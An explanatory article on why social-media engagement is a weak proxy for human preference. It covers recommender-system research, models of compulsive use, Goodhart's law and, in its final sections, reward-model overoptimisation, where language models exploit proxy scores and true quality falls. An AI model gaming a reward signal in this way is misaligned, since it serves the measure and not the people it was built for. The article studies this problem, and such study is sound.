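# Social media engagement as a weak proxy for human preference, and when it breaks down

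## What engagement records and what it is taken to measure

Engagement is the record of how people react to content online: likes, upvotes, replies, shares, clicks and viewing time. Sites collect it automatically. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) notes that most widely used platforms order their feeds by some mix of these reactions and treat them as signs of approval. AI developers also use this record. They want language models to write what people prefer to read, and votes on forum posts seem to show what that is.

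In both cases engagement serves as a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) defines engagement as behaviours, arising in the normal use of a platform, "which are thought to correlate with value" to the user, the platform or someone else. Under this definition, a behaviour can count as engagement even if the supposed correlation doesn't hold. Companies and developers want to know what people prefer, but they have a log of what people did on one site, with whatever that site showed them.

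### The kinds of engagement

| Reaction | What the person does | Another reason for doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Dwell or watch time | Stays on an item while the site keeps time | Temptation, or a phone left on the table |
| Click | Opens a link, photo or profile | Finding out what the item is |
| Like or favourite | Taps a button under the item | Bookmarking it, or ending a conversation |
| Upvote or downvote | Moves an item up or down a shared list | Going along with the votes already there |
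| Reply | Writes an answer | Anger |
| Repost, quote or share | Passes the item on | Mockery, or a warning |
| Save or bookmark | Keeps the item for later | A chore, such as a form to fill in |
| Follow | Asks for more from the author | Courtesy to an acquaintance |
| Hide, mute, block or report | Asks for less, or complains | A campaign against the author |

Dwell time and clicks are quick or passive signals that people give just by using a site, whereas upvoting, saving or writing a reply requires a decision. Recommendation researchers similarly distinguish implicit feedback, which a system infers from ordinary use, from explicit feedback, which a user gives as a judgement. They disagree about how to classify likes. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) counts them as implicit, while *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) treats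 them as explicit.

Engagement is also harder to interpret when users know that the platform is recording it. Li and colleagues interviewed 34 users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and found that they clicked and skipped on purpose to steer their feeds. The paper opens with a student who skips videos she normally enjoys because her feed has grown repetitive, so a system that treats every skip as dislike will misjudge her preferences.

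Deliberate signals are not necessarily better evidence of what users value than passive ones. Milli and colleagues studied three days of data on the notifications that Twitter sent its users. They assumed that nobody who pressed "See less often" on a tweet had valued it, started from a 50% probability that the user valued any given tweet, and fitted a statistical model to estimate how much each reaction should change that probability. A click raised it to 65%, a reply to 93% and a repost to 95%. Lingering for more than 20 seconds raised it to 99%, so this passive signal was stronger evidence than a written reply. The figures depend heavily on which links between behaviors the model includes. People often open a tweet before pressing "See less often", and when the researchers left out that link, a click lowered the probability from 50% to 32%.

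Companies also have to weigh reactions against each other, and they mostly choose the weights themselves. The documentation that X (2026) released for its "For You" feed lists 15 actions, from liking and replying to blocking and reporting. A model predicts how likely the user is to take each one, and the post's score is the sum of each probability times a weight. In August 2026 the weights were about 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, according to *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026). A rare action with a large weight can therefore add as much to the score as a common action with a small one. If a user has a 4% chance of liking a post, a 0.4% chance of replying and a 0.1% chance of copying the link, each action adds 0.02. The weights also change. By December the weight for a like was 0.708,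 according to one X user's reading of the code (Mick, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*).

Platforms generally choose such weights to improve retention, meaning whether users keep coming back. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 people from platforms and research institutions, where a common theme was that longer and more effortful reactions matter more for retention. YouTube's 2012 switch from clicks alone to clicks plus watch time reduced clicks at first but later raised retention. This gives a company good reason to prefer watch time, but it is weaker evidence that watch time measures what viewers want.

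### Quality, preference and collective preference

People read a high engagement count in at least three ways. It might mean that the content is good, for example accurate or well made, that a particular user liked it and wants more of it, or that a community ranks it above the alternatives.

Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, distinguishes quality, which he scores without regard to who sees the post, from preference, which he takes from users' survey answers. In his summary of platforms' findings, engagement is positively correlated with preference and negatively correlated with quality. He explains that engagement captures immediate appeal. That is most of what there is to judge in a joke or a picture, but not in a factual claim, because readers can see at once whether a headline is intriguing and usually can't see whether it is true. Asking them doesn't always help, since people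 often rate misinformation as informative. The negative correlation with quality may also reflect which posts are shown. Cunningham points out that a feed that hides posts that are both dull and bad will produce such a correlation among the posts people see, even if the full pool contains none.

Another problem is how to combine individual preferences into a collective one. Suppose 60% of a forum's users enjoy a post and 40% detest it. If the site counts only likes, that post can rank above one that everybody finds fairly good but nobody bothers to like.

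Economists call what a person's behaviour suggests they want a revealed preference, and what the person says they want when asked a stated preference. Engagement is a measure of revealed preference. According to Cunningham, some engineers think that users show their preferences by engaging and that second-guessing them is paternalistic. Some evidence supports this view. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a roughly chronological feed in 2020, average time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months, so ranking by engagement does find things that hold people's attention. But time spent is also a measure of behaviour, and it doesn't distinguish satisfied users from those who keep scrolling and wish they would stop.

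Stated preferences are also hard to measure. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) used a stricter method, giving young adults coins to divide among types of content. The resulting rankings were closer to the feeds participants had put together themselves than to a feed built to maximize engagement. This is some evidence that the coin method works, though one would expect the two to agree, since allocating coins and curating a feed are both reflective exercises done in front of a researcher.

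The general name for what is at issue is validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure. Milli and colleagues borrow five tests of it from the handbook of educational and psychological testing. Applied to a feed, they come to roughly this:

- Are the available reactions rich enough? A site that logs only clicks probably can't recover what users value.
- Do people press the buttons for the reasons the designers assume?
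- Do the reactions relate to each other sensibly, with a favourite counting as stronger evidence than a click?
- Does the measure predict something outside itself, such as survey answers?
- What happens after the feed starts using it? If more users complain or leave, the measure needs revising.

For their own Twitter model, they checked only whether the reactions related to each other in a sensible way. Most platforms' like counts have had even less public scrutiny.

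### Exposure and response rate

Before a like can mean anything, somebody has to see the post. The simplest way to write this down is

expected count = exposure × response rate

where exposure is how many people saw the item (and how prominently) and the response rate is the share of them who reacted. If 10,000 people see post A and 2% like it, it collects 200 likes. If 1,000 people see post B and 8% like it, it collects 80. A leads on the count by more than two to one, yet a person who saw B was four times as likely to like it.

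The split goes back at least to research on Digg, a site where users voted on news stories. *Social Information Processing in Social News Aggregation* gave each story an "interestingness", the probability that someone who saw it would vote for it, and modelled its visibility separately. In *Using a Model of Social Dynamics to Predict Popularity of News* (2010), visibility depended on the list a story appeared in, its position there, and how many pages users looked through before leaving. A story that gathered enough votes moved to the front page, where far more people saw it and it gained more votes.

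Dividing likes by views corrects for the size of an audience but not for its make-up, and the response rate depends on who is looking. *Social Dynamics of Digg* (2012) estimated interestingness separately for different groups of users, and its figures imply that a typical story won a vote from about 3% of the submitter's fans who saw it, 10% of the fans of other voters, and 0.2% of everyone else. At those rates, the same story would get around 100 votes if shown to 1,000 fans of earlier voters, but only two if shown to 1,000 strangers.

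### Four ways the count misleads

Unequal exposure is the most obvious problem with using engagement to measure preference, and ranking makes it worse. A post by an author with a million followers starts with a lead because more people see it. Platforms predict engagement largely from past engagement, including other users' reactions to the same post, so an early lead can bring a post a larger audience and still more engagement.

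People also react for reasons other than liking, as the right-hand column of the table suggests. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which researchers surveyed 715 X users about their values, then compared each user's feed of followed accounts with their algorithmic feed. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts at odds with a user's values. The researchers think this happens because people engage more with what they disagree with, and the algorithm counts angry engagement as interest. *Beyond Likes* (2025) describes likes as a form of social validation too, and as a way to gauge what others think. It is less clear how much these social uses distort likes. X hid likers' identities from third parties in June 2024, and if embarrassment had been holding people back, likes on risky posts should have risen. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not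 Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) found no such increase, although people could still see who had liked their own posts.

Cunningham and colleagues note that a small fraction of users commonly produces most of the engagement, whereas a survey can go to a random sample. Users who give explicit feedback also tend to be more expressive than others. Engagement counts, however large, may therefore be a poor guide to what all readers, or the general public, prefer. They also capture little dislike. An internal Facebook analysis from 2022 found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones, so a post that bored its readers and a post that repelled them can end up with the same count.

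Finally, people change their behaviour once the count becomes a target, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. In 2019 Facebook found that administrators outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users. Their main tactic was to copy posts that already had high engagement. The copied posts still collected likes, but Facebook could no longer learn much from those likes about the quality of the page. X now labels posts that fish for replies, and its code describes a rule under which such posts lose their credit for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that the rule was live.

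### From votes to reward models

People use engagement despite these faults mainly because the alternatives are harder to collect. Asking people to compare texts one pair at a time is slow and expensive. Platforms that survey their users reach only a small fraction of them and have to predict the remaining answers; one platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically correlated with the real responses at only about 0.2. Hundreds of millions of votes already exist, and people cast them for free.

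To train a model on votes, developers usually turn them into preference pairs. Each pair has two items, such as two replies to the same question, and a label showing which one people preferred. A reward model is trained on many such pairs to score new text. Developers use the scores to evaluate other models or to train them to produce higher-scoring text.

The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised for ranking things from paired comparisons:

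P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score A − score B)

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, since only the gap matters. Equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the model until its scores make the recorded labels as probable as possible.

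The formula handles genuine disagreement between readers well. If 73 readers in 100 prefer A and 27 prefer B, a score gap of about 1 matches that split, and data from more readers will make the estimate more precise. But the formula can't correct labels that are wrong for a systematic reason. Posts A and B from earlier had 200 likes and 80, although B was liked by a larger share of the people who saw it. A developer who labels pairs by the raw count will record that people preferred A, and training will push A's score above B's. Collecting another million pairs in the same way would make the model more confident in the wrong ranking.

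## Models of users whose behaviour differs from their wishes

Dividing likes by views corrects for how many people saw a post, but not for people acting against their own wishes, like someone who keeps scrolling at midnight while wanting to be asleep. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, modelled such a user mathematically. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips, concludes that the guest loves chips, and refills it, when the guest may have hoped the host would put the bowl somewhere else.

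Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately leave advertising and profit out of their model. Like the host, the platform has good intentions. It tries to make its users as happy as possible, but it can only observe how long they stay.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In a model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a user goes through a feed one item at a time, and two "selves" determine whether the user continues. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. If that item hooks it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides, and it thinks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. Someone who trusts revealed preference could object that a person scrolling at midnight wants to scroll, and the mathematics does not settle that dispute.

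In a simplified example, only the impulsive self decides whether to keep scrolling. A user opens a feed from a notification and, after each item, continues on impulse with probability p or otherwise leaves. They are certain to see the first item, and they see the second with probability p and the third with probability p², so the expected session is 1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p) items, which is 2 when p is 0.5 and 10 when p is 0.9. If each item is worth 0.9 to the user and the same time spent elsewhere would be worth 1, the user loses 0.1 per item. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore makes the sessions the platform records five times as long on average, while increasing the user's expected loss per visit from 0.2 to 1.

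This user never chose to open the app. The full model gives them a reason to, and it needs four quantities:

- Value (v) is what an average item is worth to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- Span (q) is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- Moreishness (p) is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self.
- The outside option (W) is what the user would gain by spending the time on something else.

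A visit has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, each item brings a net gain of v − W, and this lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, further items are worth nothing to the reflective self, but the user can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This second phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W. Adding the phases together gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

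expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self knows these averages and opens the app only if the net value is positive. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, the formulas give:

| Moreishness (p) | Items the user wants | Extra items | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | User stays away | – | 0 | 0 |

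If a platform tries increasingly moreish content, sessions will triple in length and then the user will quit, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that if the platform can change only moreishness, the content with the longest sessions always leaves the user with a net value of zero.

### When longer sessions are a good sign

Sessions can also lengthen because the content is better. In the third row of the table, span is 0.5 and moreishness is 0.75. Swapping them leaves the average session at 5 items but raises the net value from 1 to 7. The two probabilities affect session length in the same way, so the whole distribution of session lengths is identical in both cases. Even a platform with perfect records of session length couldn't use them to distinguish the two cases.

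Removing everything moreish would also be a mistake, because people often value content that appeals to impulse. Suppose value rises with moreishness, so that v = 3 + 2p, and keep the other numbers as they were. Net value then climbs from 4 to a peak of 5 at p = 0.5, and falls to zero at about p = 0.88. Session length keeps rising, from 2 items to 3 at the peak and about 9.5 when net value reaches zero, so engagement is a good guide to net value only up to the peak.

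Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the most valuable, it must either be more moreish than the most valuable content or have a longer span and a lower value per item. A long series of instructional videos fits the second description if one short video would have done.

They also prove a result in the other direction. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximizing engagement does little harm. Say that moreishness never exceeds a, and that every item's value is within b of some typical value v₀. Then the user loses at most

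2b × (session length with the most valuable content) + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

With v₀ = 3, b = 0.1, a = 0.05 and a best session of two items, the loss is at most 0.56, out of a net value of about 4. If moreishness can reach 0.5, the second term alone is 3.1, so the guarantee is nearly useless.

Theorems like these show when engagement can mislead a well-meaning platform, but not how often it does, because that depends on the values of p, q and v on real platforms, which don't appear in any log. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest some ways to learn about these values indirectly. A platform could survey people after their sessions. If moreishness exceeds span, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer, and if span exceeds moreishness, it eventually rises. A platform could also count its users, since a change that lengthens some people's sessions while driving others away has probably made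 the content more moreish. Or it could insert a suggested break into the feed. Users who still want more will carry on, while those who are merely hooked get a chance to leave, so a high rate of leaving at breaks suggests that many users were hooked.

### Why people open apps that they overuse

In the third row of the table, the user wishes they were elsewhere during three of the five items. They will still open the app tomorrow, because the whole visit is worth 1 more than staying away. An app can therefore be worth having even if the user regrets time spent on it.

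*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) provides some experimental evidence for this combination, from a 2020 field experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Some participants got a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps. Using it was optional, but 89% did, and the group's social media use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Participants were willing to pay $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three more weeks, which is hard to explain if they wanted every minute they were spending. By fitting an economic model to the results, the researchers estimated that self-control problems accounted for 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate was under 10 minutes for 22% of people and over 100 minutes for 13%.

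Allcott and colleagues put the cost of this overuse at about $20 billion a year across American users. They cite estimates that individual platforms are worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to their users, so people can overuse social media considerably and still benefit from it overall. These numbers are rough. The participants were volunteers recruited through Facebook advertisements, and short videos have become far more popular since 2020. The researchers also helped participants set their limits, so the tool alone would probably have had a smaller effect.

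The experiment also casts doubt on Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption that the reflective self can predict how a visit will go. In *Digital Addiction*, the original paper on the experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) found evidence that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems. With the numbers from the table, a user who thinks that moreishness is 0.75 when it is really 0.9 opens the app expecting a gain of 1 and ends up with a loss of 5 after a session of 11 items. If they never learn that their estimate is too low, they won't go cold turkey, and the platform won't get the one clear warning that the model provides.

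### Misleading choices between items

Engagement can diverge from value even when users have perfect self-control. A click shows that somebody preferred an item to the alternatives, but not by how much. This makes clicks a poor measure of value when most people mildly like one kind of content and a few people love another.

In an invented example, a site shows each visitor two posts, and the visitor opens at most one. Any popular post has an 80% chance of interesting any visitor, and is worth 1 to those who open it. A niche post interests only one visitor in 20, but those fans always choose it, and it is worth 20 to them. If the site shows two popular posts, 96% of visitors open something, and the average value per visit is 0.96. If it shows one of each, only 81% open something, but the average value is 1.76. A site that maximizes clicks will therefore show two popular posts and deliver about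 half the value it could. No visitor does anything they regret, but because the niche post is never shown, neither its fans nor the site's operators find out how much those fans would value it.

The site can fix this by showing everyone the mixed pair once to see who picks the niche post. It can then show niche posts to the fans and two popular posts to everyone else. Clicks go back up to 96.2%, slightly above where they started, and the average value rises to 1.91. But a site that optimises only for clicks has little reason to do this. It loses 15 percentage points on the first visit and gains 0.2 points on each later one, so it needs 75 later visits to break even. The benefit of experimenting also depends on how many fans there are. If one user in 100 is a fan instead of one in 20, the mixed pair is worth 0.99 on the first visit, hardly better than two popular posts.

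Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) argue in *Recommendation and Temptation* that finding out what people value and recommending it often won't work, because people don't necessarily consume what a platform recommends. One of the three researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.

In their model every item has an enrichment, which is its real value to the user, and a temptation, which is its immediate appeal. People choose whatever has the highest weighted average of the two, and their options include things outside the platform. Suppose a user puts a quarter of the weight on enrichment, and has these options:

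| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online gambling (off the platform) | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Lecture | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cat video | 1 | 8 | 6.25 |

If the platform recommends the most enriching item, it offers the lecture, and the user leaves to gamble. If it recommends by clicks, it offers the cat video, which the user watches for a gain of 1. The best recommendation is the science show, which is just tempting enough to keep the user from gambling. These numbers are made up, but Anwar and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 1,000 artificial users. Recommending by clicks enriched users more than recommending by their ratings when the alternatives off the platform were more tempting and less enriching than the platform's own content.

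Whether engagement is a good target depends partly on what people would otherwise be doing. For a student who should be revising for an exam, a cat video does harm, and the platform would do best to offer something dull. The model applies better to YouTube or Netflix than to a feed of short posts, because people have usually consumed a short post by the time they have seen it.

### Return visits as evidence of value

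Impulse may keep people in a session, but returning a week later looks more like a considered decision. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) propose using return visits to infer what users value on reflection. They assume that each visit makes further visits more likely, through a short-lived effect of tempting content and a lasting effect of valuable content. If a user's visits to a gossip feed bring them back within the hour but never the following week, the method attributes those returns to impulse.

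They write the rate at which a user arrives at a given moment as

rate = μ + sum over past visits of (α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

where s is the time since the past visit and μ is the rate at which the user would turn up anyway. The first term in the brackets is the impulsive effect and the second is the reflective one. Each α is the average number of further visits that the effect directly triggers, and it depends on how well the content of the visit matched that self's tastes. Each β is the speed at which the effect fades. In most of their simulations β₁ was 4 and β₂ was 1, so after one unit of time 2% of the impulsive effect was left and 37% of the reflective effect.

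Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, one can recover both sets of tastes from visit times and the content of each visit, without using likes or viewing time. The proof requires that the two effects fade at different speeds, that the content is varied enough to reveal the user's tastes, and that the content of each visit does not depend on the timing of the user's earlier visits. The last condition is demanding because recommendation systems normally use a person's history to decide what to show them.

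The researchers tested the method only on simulated users who behaved as the model assumes. It recovered the tastes well, and recommending by the estimated reflective tastes gave users the highest value possible in the simulation. Recommending by a mix of both tastes, as a stand-in for engagement, gave roughly half as much when the two conflicted even slightly. But the method needs a lot of data. One of the experiments used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all from one simulated user. A real person who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many sessions. The researchers suggest pooling the data of similar users, which would help but requires assuming that the users really are similar.

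Habit is a bigger worry. The researchers say they don't model long-term addictive behaviour, and in their simulations the estimates of the two tastes became very inaccurate when both effects faded at the same speed. The 2020 field experiment suggests that habits last. For three weeks, Allcott and colleagues paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use, and use fell by 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, these participants were still spending 12 minutes (about 8%) less per day than the control group. If cutting back has effects that last for weeks, scrolling presumably does too, whether or not the user got anything out of it, and the method would count such a slow effect as evidence of value. However, the experiment measured minutes rather than visits, and a habit isn't always bad, because people also return to things they have learned to use well.

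People may also return because everyone else is there. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used offers of real money to measure what TikTok and Instagram were worth to more than 1,000 American college students. Users wanted $55 on average to give up TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students kept using it, but they would have paid $24 on average to have it switched off for everybody on campus, themselves included. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $6. Among people who wanted a platform gone but still used it, the most common explanation was fear of missing out, which 76% gave as their main reason for using Instagram and 40% for TikTok.

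This need not involve impulse or habit. Because their friends are on Instagram, these students may be right to keep checking it. Their visits are good evidence that they prefer being there to being left out, but poor evidence that they like what they find. Overall, 57% of participants said they would prefer a world without TikTok, and 58% said the same of Instagram. Only 5% said so of Maps, which the researchers included as a comparison because it has no social side.

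## How far a weak proxy can be trusted as selection gets stronger

Students who open Instagram for fear of missing out probably still linger on the posts they like, so their viewing times carry some information about their tastes. How useful that information is depends on how closely viewing time tracks preference and how hard someone selects for it. The same proxy can help under weak selection, such as when a site shows the more popular of two posts, and do damage under strong selection, such as when a developer has a model write 10,000 replies and keeps the one with the highest predicted votes.

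### Choosing by an imperfect score

Suppose that the true values of posts and their proxy scores are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and the two are related by a straight line with random scatter. Their correlation, r, runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfect agreement). If a site takes two posts at random and prefers the one with the higher score, it picks the better post with probability

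1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

If it picks the highest-scoring of n posts, the true value of its choice beats the average by

r × m(n) standard deviations

where m(n) is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. That is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.85 for 10,000.

| Correlation (r) | Picks the better of two | Gain, best of 10 | Gain, best of 100 | Gain, best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
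| 0.2 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.46 | 0.75 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.93 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 1.23 | 2.01 | 3.08 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.85 |

A proxy that has a correlation of 0.3 with human preference puts about two pairs of posts in five in the wrong order. Yet the post it ranks highest out of 100 is on average 0.75 standard deviations above the mean in human preference, which is better than about 77% of posts. A weak proxy can therefore be worth using when there are many posts to choose from, though the returns diminish. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 increases the gain by only about half.

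The 60% is an average over all pairs, and pairs with a wider gap in score are more reliable. At r = 0.3, a post that leads by half a standard deviation is better 54% of the time, and one that leads by three standard deviations is better 75% of the time. A developer who turns votes into preference pairs can therefore get cleaner labels by discarding close pairs, but only about 3% of random pairs have a gap of three standard deviations or more.

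### Random and systematic error

A low correlation can come from random error or from systematic error, and collecting more data cures only the random kind.

If 60% of readers prefer a calm post to an angry one, and random errors flip 40% of the labels, the calm post wins 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of them. Its lead over an even split shrinks to a fifth, from 10 points to 2. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so a developer needs roughly 5² = 25 times as many labels to detect the lead as clearly. In general, a flip rate of e multiplies the data required by about 1/(1 − 2e)², which is only 1.6 when e is 10%.

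Now suppose instead that anger provokes reactions even from people who would rather have read the calm post, and that the calm post wins only 45% of the labels as a result. The chance that it comes out ahead in the data is then:

| Number of labels | Random error (52%) | Systematic error (45%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 90% | Under 0.1% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Practically zero |

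Whether an error counts as random depends on the model's input. If a reward model's only input is the text of a post, extra engagement from a lucky posting time is random error, unless posts from busy hours also differ in their text. Outrage and length are detectable in the text, so a model can learn to reward them.

Reward models tolerate a lot of random error in their training labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some of the real labels with random ones and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better answer. With a quarter of the labels replaced, accuracy was 80.4%, close to the result with clean labels. It fell to 75.7% with half replaced and to 53.2%, about the same as guessing, with all of them replaced.

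Developers can also correct for random flips during training. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) adds this correction to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The corrected version won significantly more comparisons than ordinary DPO. Real errors are rarely spread so evenly. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) considers it more realistic to assume that people mislabel close pairs more often than pairs with a clear winner. Errors on close pairs do fairly little harm because the two posts are nearly equal.

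Errors that follow a feature of the text are harder to fix, because nothing in the labels marks them as errors. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests methods for spotting bad labels in simulations that include such errors, but the simulations set aside 20% of the comparisons, with their correct labels, for validation. A developer working with likes has no correct labels unless they ask people directly.

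### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. The most-liked post of the week is probably both good and lucky, so anyone who judges it by its likes alone will overestimate it. In the example above, the best of 100 posts is 2.51 standard deviations above average on the proxy but only 0.75 in true value. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this gap as unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat, since Bayesian statistics can discount high scores according to how noisy they are. A post liked by three of its four viewers has a higher response rate than one liked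 by 600 of 1,000, but a sensible discount would usually rank the second post higher.

Extremal Goodhart happens when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails at the extremes. A post with 20 replies is probably more interesting than one with five, but a post with 2,000 replies may well contain a heated argument. *Embedded Agency* describes this kind as harder to anticipate, because things can go well for a long time and then change sharply.

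In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated only because of something else, and a person raises the proxy without affecting the goal. Interesting posts attract comments, but ending every post with "What do you think?" attracts comments without making the posts more interesting. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which doesn't improve their learning.

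Adversarial Goodhart requires other people with their own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people started breeding cobras to collect it. The page administrators in Kosovo and Macedonia who copied popular American posts did much the same with likes, and so do people who buy likes. More data helps with posts that got their likes by luck, but not with bought likes, and buyers can respond to any new filter.

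### When errors can be enormous

In the table of correlations, stronger selection always brings some further gain. This result depends on assuming bell curves, which make huge errors extremely rare.

Here is an invented example without that protection. A post's score is its quality plus ordinary luck of the same size, which gives a correlation of 0.71 between score and quality. One post in 1,000 also gets a link from a celebrity, which adds anything from 100 points to many millions, whatever the post's quality. Choosing the highest-scoring of 10 posts gains 1.08 standard deviations of quality on average, and choosing the highest-scoring of 100 gains 1.60. But with 1,000 posts the gain is only 0.84, because there is a 63% chance that at least one of them has a celebrity link. Among 10,000 posts, about ten will have one, so the largest boost decides the winner and the average gain is practically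 zero.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If only the error is heavy-tailed, an extremely high score nearly always comes from extreme error rather than extreme quality. Under some further conditions, the average quality of the items above the cut-off returns to the average of all items as the cut-off rises. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, the average instead keeps rising as long as better items exist.

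Strong selection can also be worse than no selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which form applies. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the favourable case, in which optimisation stays useful because the goal has the heavier tail.

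Like counts have a heavy tail, since a few posts get millions, but the value of posts may be heavy-tailed too. A clear explanation of how to treat burns could be worth far more than a thousand average posts. The heavy tail alone therefore doesn't show how far like counts can be trusted. Turning counts into preference pairs gives some protection against errors, because a post that wins its pair with a million accidental likes adds only one wrong label, the same as if it had led by ten likes, and one wrong label can't outweigh thousands of correct ones.

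Kwa and colleagues focus mainly on language models. When developers train a model to produce high-scoring text, they usually penalise it for shifting its outputs away from those of the original model, as measured by KL divergence. This penalty may not help when the score's errors are heavy-tailed. If a nonsense reply scores a million, a model that produces it once in 100,000 replies raises its average score by 10 while hardly changing its overall behaviour.

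Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models and found scores that were roughly normal or at least consistent with light tails. A deliberate search for high-scoring text also found nothing extreme. This is reassuring about those two models, but the proof that light tails are safe assumes that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to be false in practice.

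### Reward model overoptimisation

The best-known measurements of a proxy failing under strong selection are from the GPT-3 era, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Tracking true quality while a language model was optimized to score well would have required a vast number of human judgements, so the researchers replaced the humans with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels.

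They optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was best-of-n, which means generating n replies and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold scores:

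best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the proxy stops working. Under the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

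Proxies with more parameters and more training data stayed reliable under stronger selection. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing. Gao and colleagues point out that regressional Goodhart can't explain the fall in the gold score, because in their simple model of it, the gold score should always rise with the proxy score. They mostly blame extremal Goodhart, since the optimised replies were unlike anything in the proxy's training data.

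This happened even though the labels contained no errors by the gold model's standard. A reward model trained on likes would have the same weakness, and its labels would also be less reliable because likes differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues name this difference between labels and what people want as the main thing their set-up leaves out.

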